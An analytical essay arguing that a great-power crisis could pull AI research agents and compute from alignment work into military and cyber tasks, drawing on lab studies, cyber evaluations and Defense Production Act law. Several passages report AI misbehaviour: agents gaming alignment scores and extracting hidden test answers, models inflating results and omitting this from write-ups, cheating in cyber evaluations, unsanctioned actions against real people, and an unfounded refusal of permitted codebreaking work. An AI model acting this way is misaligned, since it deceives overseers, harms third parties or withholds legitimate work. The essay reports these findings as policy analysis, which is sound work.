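# How a great-power crisis could divert AI research agents from alignment to military and cyber work

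## The claim: a crisis could take AI researchers away from alignment

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and runs research tasks and interprets the results, working for hours or days with little human direction. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, already give such agents part of their research. This includes capabilities research, which is work to make AI systems better at tasks, and alignment research, which is work to make them reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend and to check that they do.

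A great-power crisis is a confrontation between major military powers in which leaders think war is possible soon, or in which war has begun. The claim is that such a crisis would move AI research agents, and the computers they run on, from alignment research to military and cyber work, and that barely tested models would go into service in the process. This could happen even if nobody wanted to harm alignment research, because a frightened government would have urgent uses for capable researchers, and delaying alignment research by another month would always seem acceptable.

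### What the agents do and what they run on

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written line by line, so its developers have to find out afterwards how it behaves. Alignment researchers try to shape a model's motives, and they build oversight and monitoring to catch the model if its motives turn out wrong. This gets harder as models improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, so people can no longer easily tell whether the models are acting as intended. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and it has no agreed solution. In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have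 a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more able than people).

In that Anthropic study, nine copies of Claude proposed their own ideas for one oversight problem, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum, at about $22 per agent-hour. Agents also do a growing share of a lab's everyday research. By August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Led" means the model does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

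All of this requires compute, the computing power that labs use to train, run and test their models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. An agent uses compute both to think and to run the experiments it orders. In work that Anthropic published in August 2026, each attempt to fix an alignment failure took about half an hour of training on one Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. According to Anthropic's summary, one run included more than 150 attempts.

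Those chips could be used for other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab whose customers, capabilities research and safety research all compete for the same machines, and quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Gan's illustrative lab gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Real figures are scarce, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026. Gan notes that this estimate depends on best-effort labels. According to IT之家, Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of the chips does not mean an equally small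 effort.

### The alignment window

One reason to give alignment research to AI is that human researchers' time is the bottleneck, according to a technical report by Anthropic (2026). A person has to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix holds up elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a larger reason in *AI for AI safety*, which describes two feedback loops. In one, AI does capabilities research, which produces better AI, which does more capabilities research. In the other, AI that is still safe to use does safety work, which makes it possible to use more capable AI safely. If only the first loop speeds up, Carlsmith expects that people will soon have systems they cannot control, unless they hold development back for a long time.

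The second loop has a limited period in which to work. Carlsmith defines a "sweet spot" of AI development in which frontier AI is capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get it to do so, but does not yet have the option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The alignment window is the period AI spends in this range of capability, when it can speed up alignment research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Its length depends on how wide the range is and how fast the labs move through it.

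Carlsmith acknowledges that this window may not exist, because AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. Labs might also pass through the window too quickly to benefit from it, or people might fail to get useful alignment work out of models that could in principle do it. In a footnote, he adds that the relevant actors might not put enough resources into alignment work during the window. A crisis could cause this by diverting the research agents to military and cyber work.

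In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping. How much a diversion of, say, six months would matter depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

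### What counts as mobilization

*Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010), a manual of US military doctrine, defines mobilization broadly, as assembling and organizing a nation's resources for its objectives in war or another emergency. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, defines it more narrowly, as industry moving from peacetime activity to the military programme, along with its materials, labour, capital and plant. For AI, mobilization means the rapid transfer of people, machines and materials from their normal uses to a government's urgent purposes. The most important part of this definition is the transfer, which takes these resources away from the work they were doing.

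Ordinary military purchasing need not divert AI research agents from alignment. A defence ministry that buys access to a model is another customer, and the lab can serve it by adding chips or making other customers wait. But a purchase made under contract is still mobilization if the government's order takes priority over others and the lab fills it with chips from its research clusters.

State ownership is also a separate matter, because it determines who directs a lab but not what the lab works on. A state that owned a lab outright could spend all of the lab's compute on alignment, and a government could mobilize a private lab without buying any shares in it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that governments can control frontier AI to various extents and by various mechanisms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a "US National Project" as a separate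 scenario and raises the question of what research such a project should have ready for its AIs once they can automate safety research.

A criminal gang that uses a model to break into hospitals does great damage, but it serves no government purpose and takes no chips away from alignment research. Such misuse can still lead a government to mobilize. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on how the US government could call up technical experts in an emergency, lists AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among seven plausible crises.

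Two cases test the definition. In the first, a lab volunteers its agents for cyber defence. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) records that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. This is not mobilization, because no government commandeered anything and a lab might look for flaws for the public's benefit in any year. In the second case, war looks likely, officials ask for help with the power grid, and the lab agrees the same afternoon and takes its agents off alignment experiments. That is mobilization, even though the lab was willing. Consent affects how fast the transfer goes and how much resentment it causes, but the experiments stop either way. The transfer also has some benefit for safety. Carlsmith counts better cybersecurity among the ways AI can protect people from rogue AI, since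 secure computers are harder for a rogue system to hack or escape to.

The second case is a peacetime government science programme that also serves defence, such as the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, proposes a similar "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing centre large enough to run great numbers of research agents on military problems. The definition excludes such a centre if a government builds it over several years with its own budget and machines, because nothing moves suddenly from one use to another. The centre would still add to what AEI, a Washington think tank, calls mobilization readiness, a nation's ability to convert its resources into military power. A standing programme with security-cleared staff and working software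 would make a later transfer quicker, and could make one unnecessary if the government already had all the chips it wanted.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. *The same agents and compute can serve either purpose.* Generous and colleagues describe a class of military problem that needs doctoral-level expertise from several fields but has answers that are cheap to check, such as designing shaped explosive charges or finding new ways to break codes. On their estimate, agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers, a route to breaking some codes, for a few hundred dollars. An agent that proposes alignment methods and scores them works in much the same way. The premise is false if military work needs different models, or secret data that nobody may load into a commercial data centre. It also fails in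 practice if retasking (giving an existing agent a different kind of work, with new instructions, tools, data or training) takes longer than the crisis lasts.

2. *A government in crisis would want them and could get them.* The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy finds that most of the relevant security expertise in the United States sits outside the government, which is a reason to reach for the labs. It also finds that federal hiring typically takes months when days matter, which is a reason to doubt that the reaching would succeed. Wanting and getting can fail separately. Commanders may not trust the agents, or may have adequate systems of their own. Or they may want the labs' agents badly and run into executives, employees or judges who hold them up until the emergency has passed.

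3. *Much of what it took would come out of alignment research.* The quantity at stake is the displacement share, the fraction of the compute taken for a crisis that would otherwise have gone to alignment research. Suppose a government takes 20 of every 100 chips from a lab with Gan's split. If every activity gives up a fifth, alignment research supplies one of the 20, a displacement share of 5%. If the lab shields its customers and its capabilities research as far as it can, alignment research gives up all five of its chips, and the displacement share is still only 25%. So the premise can be false as worded while alignment research loses everything it had. For it to fail in a way that leaves alignment research unharmed, the chips would have to come from customers, from capabilities research or from outside the frontier labs altogether. The last is possible in principle, since Epoch AI, a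 research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the best-resourced labs together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

4. *Models would enter service with less testing.* Labs sometimes slow down for safety in peacetime. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, Amodei wrote in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reposted. In a war scare, officials might ask for a research model, one that people inside the lab already use but that has not finished the training and testing required for release. Or the lab might compress the testing: shorten it, skip parts, or postpone it until after deployment. This would be dangerous even if alignment research kept every chip. The premise fails if armed forces make do with models that have already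 been through full testing, or if they insist on equally thorough tests themselves. Military users do demand mission assurance, which is evidence that a system will do what they need when they need it. That would rescue the testing only if it also covered what the system might do that nobody asked for.

5. *The time lost could not be made up before AI became dangerous.* In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, so an early gap costs more than a late one. There are several ways for the premise to be false. The labs might catch up afterwards by running more agents in parallel, provided that compute, and not the time of the people who check the results, is what holds the work back. A crisis might slow capabilities research as well, and so push the danger further off. Or there might be little to lose in the first place. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence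 Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, held as of early 2024, on Carlsmith's reading, that AI cannot safely do much for alignment until enhanced human researchers have made radical progress on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had a more hopeful reason in 2024, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes: a country with a healthy lead over its rivals could "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work. If mobilization produced such a lead, alignment research might end up with more time than it lost. As the same paper remarks, Aschenbrenner was also assuming that the United States would regard safety as an important goal.

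## Whether the same AI agents can do alignment research and military work

The first premise is that the same agents and compute can be used for either alignment research or military and cyber work. Researchers have tried one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6, on both kinds of work. Nine copies of it did the alignment study that Anthropic published in April 2026. In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the model completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network.

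But an army has little use for a partly completed attack, and newer models have since done much better at both kinds of work. How much a government would gain by moving them, and how much alignment research would lose, depends on how good the agents are at each.

### What agents have done for alignment research

The April study took on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI that is more able than they are. A weak model acts as the teacher and labels a set of examples, making mistakes as it goes. A stronger model then trains on those labels. It may end up no better than its teacher, or it may work out what the teacher was getting at and do better. Anthropic scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

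PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a pair of small open models and got a PGR of 0.23. The task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The nine agents then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to look. When Anthropic left the suggestions out, the agents drifted towards similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the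 researchers.

The methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on computer code, which was still twice the human result. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the code results worse. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report of the study, reports that Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method there and suspect that they set it up badly.

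The agents also tried to game the score. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer every time. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it knew about.

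Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 covered ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a small model on it, tested the result and tried again. Each fix was scored by the fraction of the gap to a perfect benchmark result that it closed. A second AI agent read every proposal before Claude ran it, to enforce rules such as a ban on copying Claude's good behaviour directly into the small model.

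Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing a score, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. The best fixes also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

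In the part of the follow-up closest to a lab's real needs, Anthropic gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, an early checkpoint of a production model, Claude Opus 4.8, to fix. The checkpoint was saved before most of Opus 4.8's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is much stronger evidence that agents can do alignment work a lab would use than April's half-point gain was. But it does not cover failures that no benchmark measures, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

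Cheating continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). That count depends on the agents revealing their attempts in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models might not do.

### What similar agents have done in cyber work and codebreaking

AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into the network in earlier tests, but it left none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time.

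Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attack runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which a real adversary's network would differ from the test network, Zero Energy. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not show how much further a model could go. A separate test by the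 security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, did find an upper limit, as the model solved none of the hard challenges in the top "Elite" class. Its overall success rate on hard challenges, which involved real software and hardware, was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Codebreaking is an older military use of mathematicians, and a general-purpose model has produced new research there too. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its stated sender. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found and verified a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key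 for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

The HAWK agents worked much as the alignment agents had. They read the literature, ran experiments in a sandbox and messaged each other about what they found. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked.

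### How far the costs can be compared

At the April rate, the $100,000 spent on HAWK would buy about 4,500 agent-hours of alignment research (100,000 ÷ 22 ≈ 4,545), enough to repeat the whole April study between five and six times. The median break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which would buy less than eight agent-hours.

These calculations are rough because the two prices cover different things. The $22 includes the cost of running the agents and of training the small models they experimented on, while the $100,000 is an estimate of usage charges alone. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the work, gives a figure of about $4 per agent-hour for the August follow-up, excluding the chips used for training. At that rate, $100,000 would buy 25,000 hours.

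An agent-hour is also a poor unit. The 60 hours on HAWK were elapsed time, with several agents working at once. If nine had worked throughout, the cost would be about $185 per agent-hour, more than eight times the April rate. The HAWK agents were also copies of a different model. None of these prices include the time people spend checking the results. When compute is scarce, a lab may be unable to buy more at the listed price, so these prices are a poor guide to which experiments would have to stop.

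As a rough estimate, one network attack costs so little that it would displace almost no alignment research. If a government had agents probe a thousand of its own networks for weaknesses at $168 each, it would spend as much as about 7,600 agent-hours cost at the April rate, or more than nine April studies. Most real networks are larger than Zero Energy, so probing them would probably cost more. A government would noticeably reduce alignment research if it ran thousands of such missions or kept large teams of agents on codebreaking for months.

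### What retasking requires

Unlike a physicist, an AI model can work on several projects at once, because a lab can run as many copies as it has chips for. A military mission therefore need not take agents away from other work, but it does take up chips and the time of the people who supervise the agents and check their work. Premise 1 matters only if those chips and people can also move to military work.

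Giving agents like these new instructions is the easiest part of redirecting them, and a lab could do it in an afternoon, since they need little direction. Anthropic's other codebreaking project in July concerned a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first refused to work on the problem, claiming that no improvement was possible. A researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a good deal of prompting, and Claude then rewrote its own working set-up. Over the next three days it worked with three substantive prompts, one of them a message of encouragement. The April alignment agents also did better without a prescribed workflow.

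Tools take longer to prepare if the agents need a realistic place to practise. The HAWK agents used published papers and ordinary mathematical software, much of which an alignment team would already have. But a good test network can take months to build, as AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy show. A government in a hurry might skip the practice and send agents straight to the real target, which would be faster but riskier.

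Restrictions on secret data can prevent agents from moving from alignment research to some military work. Agents can look for flaws in public software without such data, but they need access to intercepted messages to analyse them. Governments keep this material on approved networks, which do not normally include a lab's research cluster. Officials can either approve the cluster, which takes inspections and staff with security clearances, or install a copy of the model on government machines. The US National Security Agency's use of Mythos shows that an intelligence agency can put a frontier model to use. If the copy runs entirely on government chips, the lab's alignment experiments can continue as before.

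Labs also train their public models to refuse many requests for help with hacking, and this training has become more effective. In tests where people try to trick the model into helping, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals would not be a serious obstacle for a government that has the lab's cooperation, though they might be for an ordinary user, because labs already make versions with fewer refusals. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, and according to Thesis9, OpenAI keeps a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for a small group of approved security users. Earlier in the year, OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

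Expert supervisors may be the hardest requirement to meet quickly. The person who directed the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in the mathematics involved, and mostly gave advice on project management. But after Claude found its AES attack in a week, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so a codebreaking agency would probably have been faster, but it would have had to take its own experts off other work.

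Supervisors also have to keep the agents from taking unauthorised actions. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. A military operation would need staff who can spot such behaviour quickly, and many of the people best qualified for this work on AI safety. A crisis could therefore draw them away from alignment research even if the government supplied its own chips.

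### Cyber, intelligence and weapons

Cyber work meets these requirements most easily. Much of it needs only public software and tools the agents already know how to use, and labs have versions of the models without the usual refusals. Defensive work is simplest because a network's owner can give the agents access and confirm their findings. Attacks on foreign networks require secret information about the targets and approval from someone with the authority to give it. Even so, the models need little or no new training, and the agents could be moved to cyber work within days.

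Intelligence analysts read reports, translate messages and try to judge what a foreign government will do next. Agents could do much of the reading, but their record on work of this kind is mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. An analyst can make good use of a draft that is two-thirds right if they can tell which parts are wrong, but in a crisis they may not have time to check. Intelligence work also depends more on secret data than cyber work does, so intelligence agencies have more reason to run the models on their own machines.

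Weapons design is the poorest fit for a short crisis. Agents can write simulation code and search through many possible designs, as in the Los Alamos proposal by Generous and colleagues. But somebody still has to make the materials, build and test a prototype, and set up a factory. More compute shortens only the design stage. A better design that takes two years to reach the troops is of no use in a three-week confrontation. Leaders who expected a long war might order the work anyway, and then it could occupy chips for years.

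Premise 1 holds most firmly for cyber work and codebreaking. It also holds for the computational part of weapons design, and for intelligence analysis where agencies can solve the problem of secret data.

### Whether crisis missions are easier to check

AI agents might be better suited to crisis missions than to alignment research, because success in a crisis mission is often easier to check. An agent can see whether it has got into a network, or whether its attack on a code recovers the key. It can try thousands of ideas against such tests and keep whatever works. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a very capable model has good motives. If this is right, a government would get more out of each chip than the alignment researchers who had it before, and officials would have a respectable reason for taking the chips.

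There is good evidence that alignment research is often hard to evaluate, which may limit how much AI agents can speed it up. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective score. It also says alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating ideas to designing tests to evaluate them.

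The two kinds of work differ less sharply than the argument suggests. Some alignment problems have a usable score, as both Anthropic studies show, and some crisis missions lack one. An intelligence forecast may stay unconfirmed until the event happens, and the AES result was a codebreaking success that took far longer to check than to find. Zero Energy could show that the models got in, but with no defenders watching, it could not show whether they would have gone unnoticed, which would also matter to a military commander.

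Agents can game cyber tests too. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If officials judge an agent by the number of flaws it reports, they may receive many trivial ones.

An October 2026 study by Epoch AI shows that AI agents can struggle with research even when their results can be clearly scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way to improve a model late in its training. Their methods were compared with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for that and excluding gains that did not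 come from the method itself. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, even though they had identified in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. The researchers had to check everything by hand, which removed part of the benefit of using agents. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but the models still fell short of it. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the original paper.

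This was capabilities research, but inventing training methods is also a large part of alignment research. The HAWK result makes it hard to believe that agents are simply no good at original research, and the two results may differ because of how the work is checked. When an attack recovers a randomly chosen key, luck is not a plausible explanation. A training run gives a slightly different score each time, so an agent can keep trying until it gets a good score by chance, and each attempt uses a lot of compute. The April alignment study used less compute by choosing models so small that each training run took less than two hours. Agents seem to do best where a check is exact and takes little compute. Codebreaking and the search for software flaws often allow such checks, while alignment research has some checks that take little compute but few that are exact.

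These limits may not last long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye say that recent models already score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, and they expect to repeat it as models improve.

For now, agents do well only at alignment work whose results are scored, and a lab would lose that work first if a crisis diverted its agents. Other alignment work would suffer too. Wen and colleagues want to give agents well-specified problems so that human researchers can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ideas, which depend more on judgement. Without the agents, researchers would have to solve the well-specified problems themselves or leave them unsolved.

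## How a government can obtain AI models, computing power and staff quickly

A lab could move its agents to cyber work within days, so in a short crisis much depends on how fast a government can obtain them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is seeking access to frontier models through a voluntary testing programme. For a large military task, the government would also need chips, engineers and perhaps changes to the model itself.

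### Four routes compared

A government can ask a lab for help, use contracts it already has, issue compulsory priority orders, or run models on computers it owns. The speeds below are rough estimates for the United States.

| Route | Model access | Compute | Engineers | Changes to a model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | Yes | As much as the lab offers | Yes | Yes | Hours to days |
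| Existing contracts | Yes, on the agreed terms | What the contract covers | Usually a support team | If the lab agrees | At once for installed models, months for a new supplier |
| Priority orders | Yes, ahead of other customers | Yes, from companies that already sell it | No | Disputed | Days, unless a court intervenes |
| Government-owned compute | Only with a lab's model or an open one | Yes | No | Only with a copy of the model | Days if the machines exist, years if not |

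Voluntary help is the only route that could provide models, computing power and staff within days, and some of the groundwork exists. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The NSA has a key role in the testing, though its deputy director would not say which companies take part. A lab that lets an agency test a model has not agreed to its use in operations, but the two staffs would already know each other and have a working arrangement for sharing models, which would save time in an emergency.

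Engineers are hard to get any other way. The government has been hiring its own through Tech Force, a two-year programme that had brought in about 500 engineers by November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). They are spread across many agencies. A military branch of the programme began recruiting in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). These people could help from the first day of a crisis, but few will have run a frontier lab's research agents.

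An existing contract lets a government use a model immediately if the model is already on military networks, but a contract for a chatbot does not provide a team of AI research agents. The military may also be able to do much less with the model there than the lab's own staff can. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which had no way for other software to call the models and did not let the official build agents. This is one person's impression, and the platform's task force was already training sailors to build agents in July.

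Using government-owned compute would leave the labs' own chips free, but the United States has too little of it to rely on. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that private companies built both the data centres and the models that national security agencies depend on. The government also needs good models to run on its supercomputers, and it still can't get the best ones without a lab's cooperation.

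### Priority orders and the Defense Production Act

If a lab won't help voluntarily, the main legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in the act that people often confuse.

The president can require a company to fill defence orders before any others. The government uses this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and its legality is well established. If the government used it on an AI lab, the lab would have to put the government's requests to a model ahead of everyone else's, but the government would get the same product as other customers.

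The other power is much broader. The president can require a company to accept a contract and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he or she thinks necessary for national defence. Governments rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War and redirected medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic. But Rozenshtein cites the former military appeals judge James Baker, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea. Nobody knows how courts would treat an order to a frontier lab.

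A cloud company sells computing time, so a priority order for more of it would be fairly ordinary. A lab that rents its chips from that company could lose some of them without receiving any order itself. A lab that sells only access to its models could refuse to hand over bare chips, because the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The lab would still have to process the government's requests to its models before those of other customers. If there were enough government requests, it would have to either make its customers wait or run the models on chips from its research clusters. The government would probably need the allocation power to take a research cluster directly.

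Demands to change the product are harder still. If the government wants a model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, it can argue that the model is the same and only the conditions of sale have changed. The lab can reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favours the government, though neither side has an easy case.

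An order to retrain the model looks more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. It might also violate the lab's right to free speech, if courts treat training a model as expression. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A New York magistrate judge refused to order this in one case, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law. A lab that already makes a version with fewer refusals, as OpenAI does, would also find it harder to argue that the government is demanding a new product.

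Refusing an order can be a crime, so a lab that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it. Courts can sometimes do this within days. The government may not need to issue an order if the threat of one is enough to make the lab agree.

The Act also has limits unrelated to AI. Congress let the president's power to seize property under it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, including during the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law has extended it only to December 11, 2026, according to the trade association ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Congress could renew it quickly in a crisis, and presidents find it useful. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026)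 describes its use in June to rebuild weapons stocks after the war with Iran.

A House bill would allow priority orders under the Defense Production Act only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would make it harder to use the Act in an ordinary contract dispute, but would hardly restrain a president facing a possible war, who could declare an emergency the same day.

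### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon came close to using the Act on the frontier lab Anthropic. The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, as part of a new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

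According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new terms. Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth also threatened at that meeting to invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused the terms on February 26.

Hegseth then did nearly the opposite of what he had threatened. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Rozenshtein had pointed out in February that it is difficult to argue both that a product is a security risk and that the government must have it. Because Hegseth chose to exclude Claude, no court had to decide whether the Act can force a lab to change its terms.

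The courts disagreed about the exclusion. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

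Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

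Meanwhile, the Pentagon replaced Claude. In May it expanded the number of suppliers on its classified networks to eight. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, the military's main AI system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon missed its own 180-day deadline, which was September 2, but not by much. By the time the appeals court ruled, its decision made little difference to whether the military could work without Anthropic.

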